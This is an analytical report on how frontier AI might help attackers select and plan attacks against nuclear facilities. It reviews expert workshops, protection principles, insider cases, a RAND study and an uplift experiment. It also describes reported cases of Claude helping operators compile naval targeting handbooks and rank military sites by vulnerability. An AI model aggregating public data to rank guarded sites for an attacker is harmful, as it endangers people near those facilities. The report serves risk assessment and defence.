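# AI uplift in target selection and attack planning against nuclear facilities

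## The phases of an attack and how nuclear facilities are protected

Nuclear facilities are sites where states and companies produce, process, use, store or dispose of nuclear material. They include power plants, research reactors, fuel factories and stores for spent fuel. Nuclear security is the work of protecting them from thieves and saboteurs. The field is decades old and has its own treaty, international guidance and strict secrecy. For most of its history it had little to do with artificial intelligence. That changed as frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, became good at gathering and interpreting scattered information and writing code, abilities that are as useful to criminals as to engineers.

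How a nuclear facility spends its security budget depends partly on which phase of an attack its security manager thinks AI could help with. A manager who expects new kinds of weapon will spend differently from one who expects familiar kinds of attacker to be better informed.

A framework for answering comes from Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). Sarah Case Lackner is a former nuclear security officer of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Zaheed Kara works on AI safety. They wrote it after a series of meetings between nuclear security specialists and AI developers in the second half of 2025, and they divide an attack into three phases:

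- **Target selection**, in which the attacker decides which facility to attack, going by what is known of the material there and of the systems that run and protect the site.
- **Attack planning and skill building** (attack planning, for short), in which the attacker works out a detailed plan and acquires the skills it needs, by training, by purchase or by automating part of the work.
- **Execution**, in which the attacker carries out the plan.

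Selecting a target and planning an attack mostly require information. An attacker can do both at a distance, over months, and can easily discard a bad idea. Execution requires people and equipment at a site designed to resist them, and an attacker who fails there usually gets no second attempt. Most of the specialists at the 2025 meetings expected AI to help mainly before execution. In practice, the phases are less distinct. An attacker who finds that a plan won't work goes back to choosing a target, and an employee with a grievance never chooses one, because the target is their workplace.

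Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with AI over what the same attacker could achieve without it. Suppose someone who has never tiled a bathroom asks an AI model how many tiles to buy, which adhesive suits a damp wall and what to do first. The model provides uplift if the person would otherwise have got these things wrong. It provides hardly any if a ten-minute video would have served as well, and none to a professional tiler. Even with good advice, somebody still has to lay the tiles straight. Judging uplift therefore requires knowing who is asking, what else they could have used and whether information was what they lacked, as well as what the model produced.

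### What an attacker would be after

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, funded the VCDNP meetings and published its own summary of them. Its *Research Update* (2026) reports that the nuclear specialists repeatedly identified the same two outcomes as the most severe.

One threat is the theft of material that someone could use in a nuclear device. The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material sorts material into categories, of which Category I is the most sensitive. It covers 2 kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium or uranium-233, or 5 kilograms or more of uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to at least 20 per cent. "Unirradiated" broadly means that the material has not spent time in a reactor. Ordinary uranium fuel for power reactors is enriched to well below 20 per cent, so the sites where specialists worry most about theft are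 largely different from those where they worry most about sabotage.

The other outcome is radiological sabotage, which is damage to a facility that releases radiation beyond its boundary. The official phrase is "unacceptable radiological consequences", and each state sets its own threshold. Lackner and Kara explain that the phrase generally means a release large enough to harm people outside the perimeter. For scale, they point to the Chernobyl accident, whose radiation effects remain significant nearly forty years later.

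Both documents leave out the "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Lackner and Kara did so to keep their scope manageable, which is reasonable but limits their conclusions. In *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), a chapter of a National Academies study of American strategy against nuclear terrorism, a committee of specialists found that the technical barriers to such devices are much lower than those to a nuclear weapon, and that the source material is more available and often less secure. Conclusions about how much AI helps an attacker against a heavily guarded reactor therefore do not apply to a hospital's radiation source.

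Specialists have long regarded access as the main obstacle to both theft and sabotage. A thief has to get past guards and fortified barriers to reach the material, and a saboteur has to reach the systems that prevent a release, either in person or through a computer network. Knowledge of how a nuclear device works has been less of a constraint. In 1977 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned that a small group could possibly design a crude nuclear explosive if it already had fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction. Almost half a century later, the National Academies committee similarly concluded that getting enough fissile material is still the hardest part of building an improvised device, and that expertise is not the most significant barrier.

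Access is the largest obstacle, but not necessarily the only one. The committee expected an improvised device to be unreliable and prone to accidental detonation, with a low and unpredictable yield. Lackner and Kara think a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but they consider a crude device made with public information possible.

The other qualification is that "knowledge" can mean knowledge of nuclear devices or knowledge of what a particular facility holds and how its operator protects it. A model that restates textbook physics does little for an attacker who has no material, but one that assembles a picture of a guarded site might do more, because protection rests partly on outsiders not having that picture. The Frontier Model Forum infers from its own review of security practice that the usual approaches work in part by limiting what malicious actors can learn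 about how specific materials and facilities are secured. Information can therefore matter even when access is the bottleneck, since it is one of the things an attacker needs to gain access.

### How facilities keep attackers out

Each state writes its own security rules, but their common reference is the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). This guidance reflects a broad consensus among the agency's member states, and the agency is now revising it. Most of its recommendations follow from a few principles.

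Defence in depth means several independent layers of protection, physical and digital, all of which an attacker must overcome. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting past each of three layers. The chance of getting past all three is one in a thousand if the layers are independent, but one in ten if a single failure opens them all. Much of nuclear security therefore involves finding hidden dependencies that the layers share, such as a supplier, a power source or a person with authority over all of them.

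Under the graded approach, protection increases with the consequences of failure. Weapons-usable material and the systems that prevent a release get the strictest measures, while an office building on the same site gets much less. Operators usually arrange this in nested areas, with tighter controls toward the centre. Because money and guards are limited, uniform protection would leave too little where the consequences are worst. If the approach works, the targets where an attack would do the most harm are also the best protected, so an attacker gains most by finding a place where the grading is wrong.

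Once an attack on a nuclear facility begins, protection succeeds if responders arrive before the attacker finishes. Cameras, sensors and network monitoring detect the attack, barriers and restricted areas delay it, and armed guards or outside forces respond. Operators also isolate critical control systems from other networks, which slows an intruder who has got into the office computers. Because the response starts only after someone notices the attack, the barriers still ahead of the attacker at that point need to hold until help arrives.

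All of these measures act during the execution of an attack. Security practice also aims to stop attacks long before then, which the Frontier Model Forum calls the primary goal of both defence in depth and the graded approach. Operators and regulators restrict sensitive details about sites, transport and security arrangements to make it hard for a would-be attacker to choose a target or draw up a workable plan. These restrictions are the part of the system most exposed to AI, which is good at gathering and combining information but does not directly weaken fences or guards.

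How strong this protection must be depends on the design basis threat, the official description of the attackers a facility must be able to defeat. It sets out what the operator should assume about them, such as their capabilities and whether they have inside help, and the operator designs protection to meet it. According to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a history from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), the concept entered the IAEA's guidance with the 1999 revision. The same revision separated the requirements against theft more clearly from those against sabotage and added a chapter on sabotage. The separation makes sense because a thief, unlike a saboteur, has to get out with the material.

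How AI uplift affects a facility depends partly on its design basis threat. If that description already assumes a well-informed, well-trained group, AI that informs attackers better may leave the required level of protection roughly unchanged, but more people could become that kind of attacker. Lackner and Kara raise this concern when they suggest that help with gathering and analysing information might significantly increase the capabilities of "even a less capable actor". If the description assumes an attacker who knows little, the facility's protection may be inadequate. Outsiders cannot tell which situation is more common, because states generally keep the details of these descriptions secret.

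### Who has attacked or stolen from facilities

The National Academies committee noted that there was no known case of terrorists acquiring a nuclear weapon, an improvised nuclear device or a dirty bomb in the fifteen years after a US commission on weapons of mass destruction reported in 2008. It also found, from government reports and open literature, that knowledgeable insiders had sabotaged nuclear facilities, though rarely. Attempted cyberattacks on infrastructure, including nuclear facilities, are increasing. In the relatively few publicly reported cyber breaches of nuclear facilities, intruders took employee records, corporate data and non-sensitive technical data. Ransomware, which locks a computer system until the owner pays, has temporarily disabled monitoring systems at a small number of plants without affecting their operation or causing a radioactive release. More recently, states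 have deliberately attacked nuclear sites during armed conflict, which is a different problem from terrorism and one that facility guards cannot solve alone.

An insider is a person with authorised access who carries out or assists an attack. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear security, states that insiders were involved in nearly every documented case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known.

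The claim covers only documented cases whose details have become public. Cases with an insider may be easier to reconstruct, since staff records and colleagues' memories survive. Outsiders who gave up at the fence are not counted, because they stole and damaged nothing. There are also too few cases to estimate precisely how likely the next attacker is to have inside help. Still, the pattern fits the way facilities work. An insider can pass several layers of protection with a single authorisation, although defence in depth is meant to keep those layers independent. NTI adds that insiders know the systems and their weaknesses, have their colleagues' trust and can take their time.

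The sabotage at Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear power reactor, shows how seriously specialists take insiders and how uncertain a real case can be. In August 2014 somebody deliberately damaged the plant's steam turbine, triggering an automatic shutdown. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, so the event fell well short of radiological sabotage as specialists define it. According to *Doel 4*, by the operator Electrabel, 600 people worked on the analysis and repairs, and the plant restarted only on 19 December. The company also described lasting effects on its staff.

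The investigating magistrate closed the sabotage case without identifying a suspect or charging anyone, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. NTI nevertheless calls the perpetrator an insider, while the National Academies committee attributes the act to "an unidentified organization". An insider is the more natural explanation for sabotage inside a guarded plant, but that remains an inference. NTI also reports that the investigation found two employees with access to vital systems who had earlier left Belgium to fight for terrorist groups in Syria, though it does not connect them to the sabotage. The discovery mattered because it showed that people with such allegiances had held trusted positions.

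Belgium responded by expanding surveillance and by applying two-person and three-person rules more widely. These rules forbid anyone from carrying out certain sensitive activities alone, so an insider has to deceive or recruit a colleague. Other plants also use psychological testing and train staff to notice worrying changes in behaviour.

The prominence of insiders makes it harder to estimate what AI adds. A model that pieces together a picture of a plant from public sources is much more useful to an outsider without inside help than to an employee who already knows the plant. The outsider would otherwise need an accomplice to supply that picture. But an accomplice also supplies authorised access, which information about a facility cannot provide.

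## What the experts concluded in 2025 and how firm the agreement is

The view that AI would help an attacker mainly before an attack begins comes from a small series of private discussions. The VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum held the two main meetings online, in July and October 2025, and also consulted nuclear and AI experts individually and in groups. Lackner and Kara published the results that December.

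The experts had little earlier work to build on. AI developers had worked to keep their models from helping anyone make biological weapons and were paying increasing attention to chemical weapons, but they had discussed nuclear weapons less. Lackner and Kara suggest that this was because the subject seemed to require deep nuclear expertise and access to secrets. The organisers avoided that problem by asking about the security of materials and facilities instead of weapon design, since specialists can discuss security in general terms.

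### What the organisers asked

The discussions followed three questions:

- Which capabilities of frontier models pose the most risk of uplift to someone planning to steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility?
- What does assessing that risk require that neighbouring fields, such as cybersecurity and infrastructure security, do not already provide?
- Which countermeasures would work best, and who could put them in place?

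The first question was which capabilities matter most, so the result is a ranking. None of the three questions required an estimate of how much AI helps.

The organisers considered only people misusing general-purpose models, including models that reason in steps, interpret images or act with some independence. They left out radioactive sources outside nuclear facilities and attacks on AI systems that the facilities use. The second omission matters for a finding about new modes of attack, because a plant's own AI is one of the more obvious places to look for one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, describe how attackers can manipulate an AI system through its inputs. They consider such attacks particularly serious where an organisation has built the system into sensitive work.

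The Frontier Model Forum paid for the meetings, but Lackner and Kara describe their report as independent research and its findings as their own. The VCDNP listed Kara as the Forum's AI Safety Manager for a panel discussion on the subject on 2 December 2025. The finding that AI helps attackers reflects poorly on the companies that sell it, but the further conclusion that most of the responsibility for managing the risk will fall on the nuclear side is more convenient for those companies. None of this shows that the funding influenced the findings, but they would be more convincing if a group without a stake in the answer had repeated the exercise.

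### What the participants agreed

According to Lackner and Kara, participants "generally agreed" that AI's main uplift is likely to come in target selection and attack planning, where gathering and processing information is most useful. They thought AI would most likely help attackers choose vulnerable targets better and faster "rather than present entirely new modes of attack".

The civil nuclear sector publishes a great deal about its facilities, partly because regulators and neighbours expect it to. This material is too extensive and technical for most people to draw useful conclusions from it without a machine's help. Participants thought the main risk was that a model could analyse it quickly. The panellists in December also thought the volume of public information set the nuclear sector apart from other critical infrastructure.

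Participants expected less uplift in execution overall but did not rule it out. They noted that a model's ability to write code could help with cyberattacks, whether mounted alone or in support of a physical attack.

The finding is easy to overstate because the participants said where AI would help most but left open whether the help would be large. Specialists could accept it whether they think AI adds very little to an attack or a lot.

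### New to the attacker or new to the world

Two other accounts seem to go further. The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 update also calls AI a possible accelerant of existing threats rather than a source of entirely new ones, but its list of worrying capabilities includes help in identifying "novel vectors of physical or cyber attack". The December panel, whose speakers included staff of the IAEA and INTERPOL, the international police organisation, also discussed new capabilities. One highlight in the VCDNP's summary is that AI can "even provide new capabilities to less sophisticated adversaries", with the growth of cybercrime as the example.

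The panel's point is compatible with the finding. A poorly trained group that can now do what only a well-trained one could do before has gained a capability that is new to it, even if its mode of attack is decades old. The VCDNP's announcement of Lackner and Kara's report also mentions both enhancing attackers' existing capabilities and providing new ones.

The Forum's "novel vectors" are harder to fit in. A vector is the route an attack takes, and whether a new one counts as a new mode depends on how broadly one defines a mode. If "cyberattack" is a single mode, an unnoticed way into a computer network is only a new instance of it, and the Forum and the VCDNP agree. The finding therefore allows for a good deal of novelty within familiar modes, and a route nobody had considered can surprise a security manager as much as a new kind of weapon. The Forum says only that such capabilities "could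 theoretically" weaken long-standing obstacles, and it calls its list preliminary.

### Whether the newest models add much

Some experts at the meetings doubted that even the acceleration was new, since the ability to sift large amounts of data quickly is not unique to the latest models. Lackner and Kara accept that this leaves some uncertainty about how much the newest models add.

The doubt matters for policy because restricting new models may achieve less than it seems to. Search engines and data-mining software have sifted documents for decades, and older AI models can summarise technical reports. If an attacker could do most of the work with those tools, AI as a whole might provide considerable uplift while the newest models provided little of it, and nobody can recall older models that people have already downloaded.

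A search engine returns documents, but somebody still has to understand them, notice which ones matter and work out what they imply together. The participants' main concern was that a model could draw those conclusions. A less capable attacker is most likely to get stuck without that help, so the doubt about AI uplift is stronger for an experienced group with its own analysts than for a novice.

Researchers could narrow the disagreement with an experiment that gives similar teams an older model, a newer model or ordinary search tools, sets them a harmless task with the same structure as the real one, and compares the results. Researchers who study biological risks often use such stand-in tasks because testing the real task could break laws or treaties, as Bengio and colleagues explain. The 2025 discussions included no such experiment. Lackner and Kara reply to the doubters that "frontier"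 is a moving label and that new risks may emerge as models gain powerful new capabilities. This is a good reason to keep checking, but it does not resolve the doubt about the models of 2025.

### How much weight the agreement can bear

Neither Lackner and Kara nor the Frontier Model Forum reports the number of participants, a vote or any estimate of probability. "Generally agreed" could mean that nineteen out of twenty experts were confident, or that twelve were fairly sure and the rest kept quiet. Organisers can distinguish these cases by asking each expert to write down an estimate before the discussion, then publishing how far the answers differ.

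The Frontier Model Forum has since taken a more structured approach to a related problem, rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Under the method in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* (2026), assessors score each jailbreak in four categories. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. Nobody has published a comparable check on the nuclear judgement.

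The report, the update and the panel came out of one collaboration, so they do not count as three separate confirmations. Lackner moderated the panel, Kara spoke on it, and the Forum took part throughout. The panel and the half-day meeting before it took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Forum refers to "virtual and in-person workshops", while the VCDNP's report draws on two virtual meetings, so the Forum may also mean the December meeting. If so, its update rests on slightly more discussion, but largely among the same people.

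Lackner and Kara point out that few people know both fields well. The nuclear specialists and the developers therefore had to rely on each other to explain what an attacker would need and what the models could do. Secrecy rules made this harder. The Forum notes that AI companies cannot design good tests for dangerous capabilities without realistic information about threats and weaknesses, much of which states keep classified.

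The judgement could also be better founded than it looks, because some specialists may have known of evidence they could not share. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page describes continuing work on the subject and says that the Forum will release material only after careful expert review, because publication could itself create hazards. This policy is sensible, and it means that a thin public record doesn't prove that nobody has done the work. Still, outsiders can't give much weight to evidence they can't examine.

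The judgement is also becoming dated. The second of the two main meetings took place in October 2025, and the panellists in December warned that nobody can accurately predict how frontier AI will advance. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own has doubled about every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate, it would have roughly quadrupled between the first meeting and the autumn of 2026. Task length does not measure skill at planning attacks, but its growth shows how quickly descriptions of AI capabilities go out of date.

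The finding that AI helps most where an attacker needs information deserves more confidence than the prediction that AI is unlikely to open entirely new modes of attack. These models are well established as tools for working with text, images and code, and most of what happens before an attack consists of such work. The prediction is harder to support, because a group's failure to think of a new mode in a few meetings is only weak evidence that none exists.

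### What has appeared since

No later published survey of nuclear specialists appears to repeat or reject the judgement. General assessments of AI risk have mostly concentrated on other dangers. In their chapter on malicious use, Bengio and colleagues give separate sections to criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, but none to nuclear risks. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from October 2026, makes nine testable predictions about how such an attack might happen, all limited to cyber, biological and chemical terrorism. A cyberattack could target a nuclear plant, but the paper does not treat nuclear facilities as a separate category. Neither document therefore supports or contradicts the 2025 judgement.

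Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI has so far mainly made existing kinds of cyberattack faster or larger in scale rather than created new ones, which resembles the nuclear finding. They base this partly on reports of real incidents, which the nuclear specialists did not have, but they caution that an observed rise in attacks could reflect better detection as well as help from AI. This similarity gives some support to the idea that attackers first use AI to do familiar things faster, but it cannot show how AI would affect a physical attack on a guarded site.

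Writers on terrorism have reached similar conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from CTC West Point, a US military research centre on terrorism, is more sceptical. It argues that many of the anticipated threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. This history makes exotic new weapons less likely, but it is a weaker reason to expect terrorists to ignore AI models, many of which are now cheap and easy to use.

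One official assessment, the British government's National Risk Register for 2026, does describe civil nuclear power plants as facing AI-enhanced cyberattacks and insider threats, according to *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026). Both are familiar modes of attack, which fits the view that AI strengthens what already exists. But the register associates AI with a way of carrying out an attack, while the specialists in 2025 put more weight on the choice of target and the plan.

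The closest thing to an experimental test is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Amazon researchers and outside specialists. In it, 527 people without expert knowledge were each asked to plan an attack in an imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. One group could use only public tools such as a search engine, a second had a frontier model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised the plan with it on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped to produce.

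The researchers set a demanding test for what they called material uplift. On at least one measure, the model had to improve both plans written from scratch and revised plans, and each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range. The model did not pass in the nuclear scenario, which had about 45 people in each group, even though it gave expert-level instruction in about a quarter of the nuclear cases.

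This looks like evidence against the 2025 judgement, at least on planning, but the task was different. Participants in the nuclear scenario played a smuggler moving material across a border and were not asked to attack a protected facility. A real improvement could also have been too small to reach the threshold. The scores were experts' opinions of written plans that nobody carried out.

The researchers did find material uplift in the radiological scenario, where the model improved the technical quality of plans written from scratch. After they added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded their thresholds in a second round of testing. The experiment's clearest effect was therefore in an area that the 2025 meetings had left out.

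Gupta and colleagues also gave every participant a target in advance, so their experiment provides no evidence about target selection, one of the two phases in which the specialists expected AI to help most.

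## Target selection: how AI changes the choice between facilities

An attacker choosing between nuclear facilities needs the same kinds of facts about each one, such as what material it holds, how much harm an attack there could do and how likely the attack is to succeed. Knowing one site well isn't enough, because a site is an easy or hard target only relative to the others. The quality of the choice therefore depends mostly on what the attacker can learn and how well they interpret it.

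If a person needs a month to understand the public record of one facility, comparing ten takes most of a year, and the notes on the first may be out of date by the end. An attacker without AI is therefore likely to settle for a site that is nearby, famous or already familiar. AI could change that choice by reducing the work a full comparison takes.

### Why aggregation suits language models

Aggregation means combining many harmless pieces of information into a sensitive conclusion. Suppose a bakery shortens its hours, advertises its second oven for sale and stops taking orders for December. Each fact is public and trivial, but a customer who notices all three can guess that the bakery is about to close, which the owner has not told anyone.

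Lackner and Kara's main concern about target selection is aggregation. They worry that a frontier model could combine scattered public data to identify vulnerable facilities, or to find a weakness that makes one facility a better target than another.

The amount of material the civil nuclear sector publishes, and how technical it is, used to protect facilities because few would-be attackers had the time and training to understand it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that people often had to request the information and then combine it by hand. Whoever received a request also learned that a stranger was interested. These obstacles weren't designed as security measures, so there may be no one responsible for noticing when they stop working.

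Language models lower all of them. They process text much faster than people do, can explain specialist vocabulary, and let a user ask the same questions about every site. That consistency helps comparison, because a person who skims the later files may misjudge those sites.

Something similar has already happened in cybercrime. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes criminals who used AI to understand unfamiliar and obscure computer systems. It concludes that obscurity no longer protects anything connected to the internet. A guarded nuclear site has much more than obscurity to protect it, but the public record is also obscure because it is large and technical, and there is little reason to expect this obscurity to hold up better against AI.

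Aggregation also makes it harder to decide what to publish. An official who reviews documents one at a time can judge each of them correctly and still, over twenty years, release a collection that supports a sensitive conclusion. The official also can't know what other organisations will publish later.

Aggregation is limited by the information available to the model, and states keep the most sensitive details out of public view. The information may also be out of date, because an operator may have changed the site's protection since it was published. Errors also accumulate across inferences. If a conclusion depends on four independent inferences, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only about 41 per cent, and the attacker may have no safe way of checking the conclusion.

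### Five invented sites

Made-up numbers can illustrate the value of a better choice. Suppose a group of attackers is choosing among five sites. Its attack would have a 2 per cent chance of success at two of the sites, 4 per cent at another two, and 13 per cent at the last.

If the group picks a site at random, its chance of success is 5 per cent, the average of the five sites. If it knows which site is weakest and attacks there, its chance is 13 per cent, or 2.6 times as high, with the same training, weapons and method of attack.

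Most attackers would have only partial information. Suppose the group identifies the weakest site with probability *q* and otherwise picks at random. Its chance of success is then 13*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 + 8*q*, per cent. If it identifies the weakest site half the time, its chance is 9 per cent. Even partial information therefore raises the chance of success, and any increase in *q* raises it further.

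Suppose the operator of the weakest site improves its protection until the group's chance of success there falls to 4 per cent. An informed group then has at most a 4 per cent chance, and a group choosing blindly has a 3.2 per cent chance.

| How the group chooses | Chance of success before the improvement | Chance of success after it |
|---|---|---|
| Picks blindly | 5% | 3.2% |
| Finds a weakest site half the time, otherwise picks blindly | 9% | 3.6% |
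| Always finds a weakest site | 13% | 4% |

Perfect information was worth 8 percentage points before the improvement and only 0.8 afterwards. Its value depends on the gap between the weakest site and the average, which AI does not create, so even a flawless model would add little to the choice between sites with nearly equal protection. This is how the specialists in 2025 could expect AI to help with target selection without expecting any new mode of attack.

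Starting from a blind choice exaggerates what AI adds. A group that reads the news and uses a search engine might find the weakest site a quarter of the time without AI, which would give it a chance of 7 per cent. If a model then helps it find the site half the time, its chance rises to 9 per cent, and the uplift is 2 percentage points instead of 4. When some of the experts objected that sifting data quickly is nothing new, they were in effect claiming that attackers already start well above 5 per cent.

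### Where the example breaks down

The example assumes that the group is equally willing to attack any of the five sites, but many attackers would not be. A group with a grievance against one government or company may consider only the facilities that belong to it, and if there is only one, the group has no choice to make. If the group would accept any site except the weakest, its best choice gives 4 per cent and a blind one gives 3, so better information adds one percentage point.

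Distance matters in a similar way. A group may need a place to stay, local contacts and the local language, and it may have none of these near the site that looks weakest. The chances in the example already account for this because they were set for one particular group. A model that ranks sites from public information would rank them for a typical attacker, so its order could be wrong for the group that asked.

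Attackers also care about an attack's symbolic value. A failed attack on a famous plant might bring a terrorist group more attention than a successful one on a site nobody has heard of. Successful attacks differ in how much damage they do, and under the graded approach the easiest site to attack may well be the one where success does the least. Suppose a successful attack on the 13 per cent site would do a quarter of the damage of one on any other site. For an attacker who wants to maximise average damage, that site is then equivalent to one of the others with a 3.25 per cent chance of success, so the 4 per cent sites are better choices.

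Wrong inferences can make a group worse off than if it had guessed. If a model names the wrong site and the group trusts it, the group ends up at one of the other four, where its average chance is 3 per cent. If the model is right half the time and misleading the other half, the group's overall chance is 8 per cent. If the model is right less than one time in five, the group would do better to choose at random.

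A model could rank facilities badly if the public record is consistently misleading. An operator that publishes a frank account of its shortcomings, and of how it fixed them, may look weaker than one that publishes almost nothing. An attacker relying on a ranking based on public material could then choose a well-run site because its operator was open.

Finally, the example keeps the number of attacks fixed. A group that would not risk its members' lives for a 5 per cent chance might do so for 13 per cent, so better information can lead to more attacks as well as better aimed ones. Better information can also discourage attacks. After the improvement in the table, a better informed group can be more certain that no site offers more than a 4 per cent chance. Some groups would then give up, while others would look for a target outside the nuclear sector.

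### An early test of public information

Long before language models existed, officials were asking whether public information helps attackers choose targets. After the September 2001 attacks, US federal agencies hurriedly restricted access to some of their geospatial information, which describes where places are and what is there. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency then asked RAND, a US research organisation, how much of this kind of information an attacker could use. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) summarised the results in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*.

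The researchers imagined attacks on many kinds of site and worked out what the attackers would need to know. To find out what information was available, they searched more than 5,000 federal web sites, identified 465 federal sources and picked out 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain sensitive information. They also examined more than 300 non-federal sources to see whether an attacker could get the same information elsewhere.

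Before consulting the team's targeting experts, RAND's geospatial specialists thought 493 of the 629 datasets, or 78 per cent, looked relevant to an attacker. After the targeting experts compared the datasets with what attackers would need, only 36, or 5.7 per cent, still looked useful. The team found only four, or 0.6 per cent, that were both useful and hard to replace from other sources, and none that an attacker could not do without.

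The fall from 78 per cent to under 6 suggests that a sensitive subject is a poor guide to whether information would help an attacker. Agencies had taken 39 of the datasets offline since the attacks, including the four that mattered most. None of the other 35 was as significant.

Baker and colleagues also found that the same or better information was often available from businesses, universities, local governments and private citizens. An attacker could often observe the site in person. One who can't find out enough about a site can choose another or change the plan.

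They treated selecting a target and planning an attack as separate needs. Their most relevant result for the 2025 judgement is that information for selecting and locating targets was abundant, while public information for planning was scarce, because planning required detailed and current knowledge of a site's interior and security.

AI can still add to target selection even though attackers already had plenty of information, because the difficulty then is reading and comparing it, which a language model makes easier. Also, most of the 36 useful datasets helped an attacker locate a site, and only about a quarter helped in choosing between sites. The locations of nuclear power plants are already public. The specialists in 2025 worried that an attacker might learn which facility is weakest, and RAND made an exception to its reassuring conclusion for information that reveals non-obvious weaknesses.

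Thirteen of the study's 36 useful datasets were analytic tools, many of which combined information from several sources so that users could easily compare sites. The researchers thought such tools might help an attacker choose a better target, although simple analysis of other sources could reproduce most of them. In 2004 somebody had to build each tool for a particular kind of comparison, but a language model can now make many such comparisons on request.

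The team judged each dataset separately and did not examine what new sensitive information might emerge from combining them. It stated that its results did not rule out an attacker combining them to find such information. The 5.7 per cent figure is therefore little evidence of what the whole collection would reveal to someone who could read all of it.

The study found no compelling evidence that attackers try to find the optimal target, which counts against the five-site example. If attackers settle for a site that seems good enough, a tool that finds the best one will change fewer attacks than the example's arithmetic implies. They may have settled for less because thorough comparison was so laborious, in which case easier comparisons could change their habits, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

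The results are hard to apply to nuclear facilities for other reasons too. The study covered everything from farms to banks, and its percentages are not specific to the nuclear sector. The general finding that substitutes are plentiful may not hold for nuclear plants, because the team gave detailed technical information about them as an example of something with few alternative sources. The rankings were also expert judgements, which the researchers called rough estimates, and nobody tested whether people with the datasets chose better targets than people without them.

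The title of RAND's 2004 press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists*, overstates the findings of the study it announced. The researchers wrote that they could not determine whether federal information gave attackers a special benefit.

### A case of AI-assisted targeting

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an operator linked to Iran had used its language model, Claude, to collect and analyse public data and develop targeting recommendations against US naval forces in the Middle East. With Claude's help, the operator built a program that compiled the results into handbooks for identifying ships and tracking their positions. The operator also had Claude gather research on weaknesses in shipboard systems. Anthropic banned the account, developed ways to detect similar activity and passed what it had learned to government authorities.

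The operator aggregated public data, evidently expecting the handbooks to be more useful than the separate pieces. This happened during the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran in late February, so the operator had a much stronger reason than most to produce something usable.

How much the handbooks helped is unknown. Mint's news report *US-Iran war* notes that Anthropic does not indicate whether the operators successfully used Claude to attack a ship or a naval base. Press coverage can make the case sound more conclusive than it is. The headline of Ceder (2026), *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says*, names Iran, whereas Anthropic links the operator to Iran without saying which government body, if any, ordered the naval work. Anthropic does report that the same account developed software for Iranian state systems. Outsiders cannot examine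 the account's conversations with the model, so they have to rely on the company's description of what the account did.

The case is better evidence that attackers want this kind of help than that the help gives them much uplift. In the same report, Anthropic describes uplift in cyber operations as the extra harm AI makes possible and judges it by an operation's speed, scale and depth, but gives no such estimate for the naval case. A state at war has intelligence analysts who could have compiled similar handbooks, perhaps more slowly. Still, the operator thought Claude was worth using and may have had other options. The operator did not use Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards.

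Targeting a ship also differs from targeting a nuclear facility. A ship moves, so an attacker has to find its current location, and a state with missiles can strike it from a distance. A thief or saboteur has to get into a nuclear facility, whose location is fixed, and needs to know which facility offers the best chance of doing so. The naval case is not evidence that Claude could have ranked guarded sites by weakness.

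Another of Anthropic's cases comes closer to such a ranking. An operator based in China used Claude to build software that ranked an opponent's military sites by value and vulnerability and worked out which to suppress first. Claude helped write the program, but the results would depend on the data and assumptions that went into it. Anthropic doesn't report whether the rankings were accurate, and their accuracy can't be judged from how the output looks.

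Models are at least getting better at some of the underlying skills. Anthropic reports that successive models are making consistent progress on its simulated tests of tasks such as locating people from fragmentary information. Locating a person differs from judging how well a facility is protected, but both require drawing a conclusion from scattered clues.

In the cyberattacks that Anthropic investigated, people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, even where AI agents did much of the other work. The company also expects automation to make more targets worth attacking, because each attempt costs less. A cybercriminal with enough computing power can attack dozens of organisations at once and see which attacks succeed, so choosing well becomes less important. A group that sends armed people to a nuclear facility can't try many targets at once, and if the model was wrong about the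 site, the group may not find out until the attack has begun.

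## Attack planning: what AI adds to a plan and what it cannot supply

A group that has chosen a facility needs a plan, people able to carry it out and a way to get them to the part of the site that matters. Lackner and Kara put planning and skill building in a single phase, but AI affects them differently. Language models easily produce text, which makes up most of a plan, but they cannot supply skilled people or access to a guarded area.

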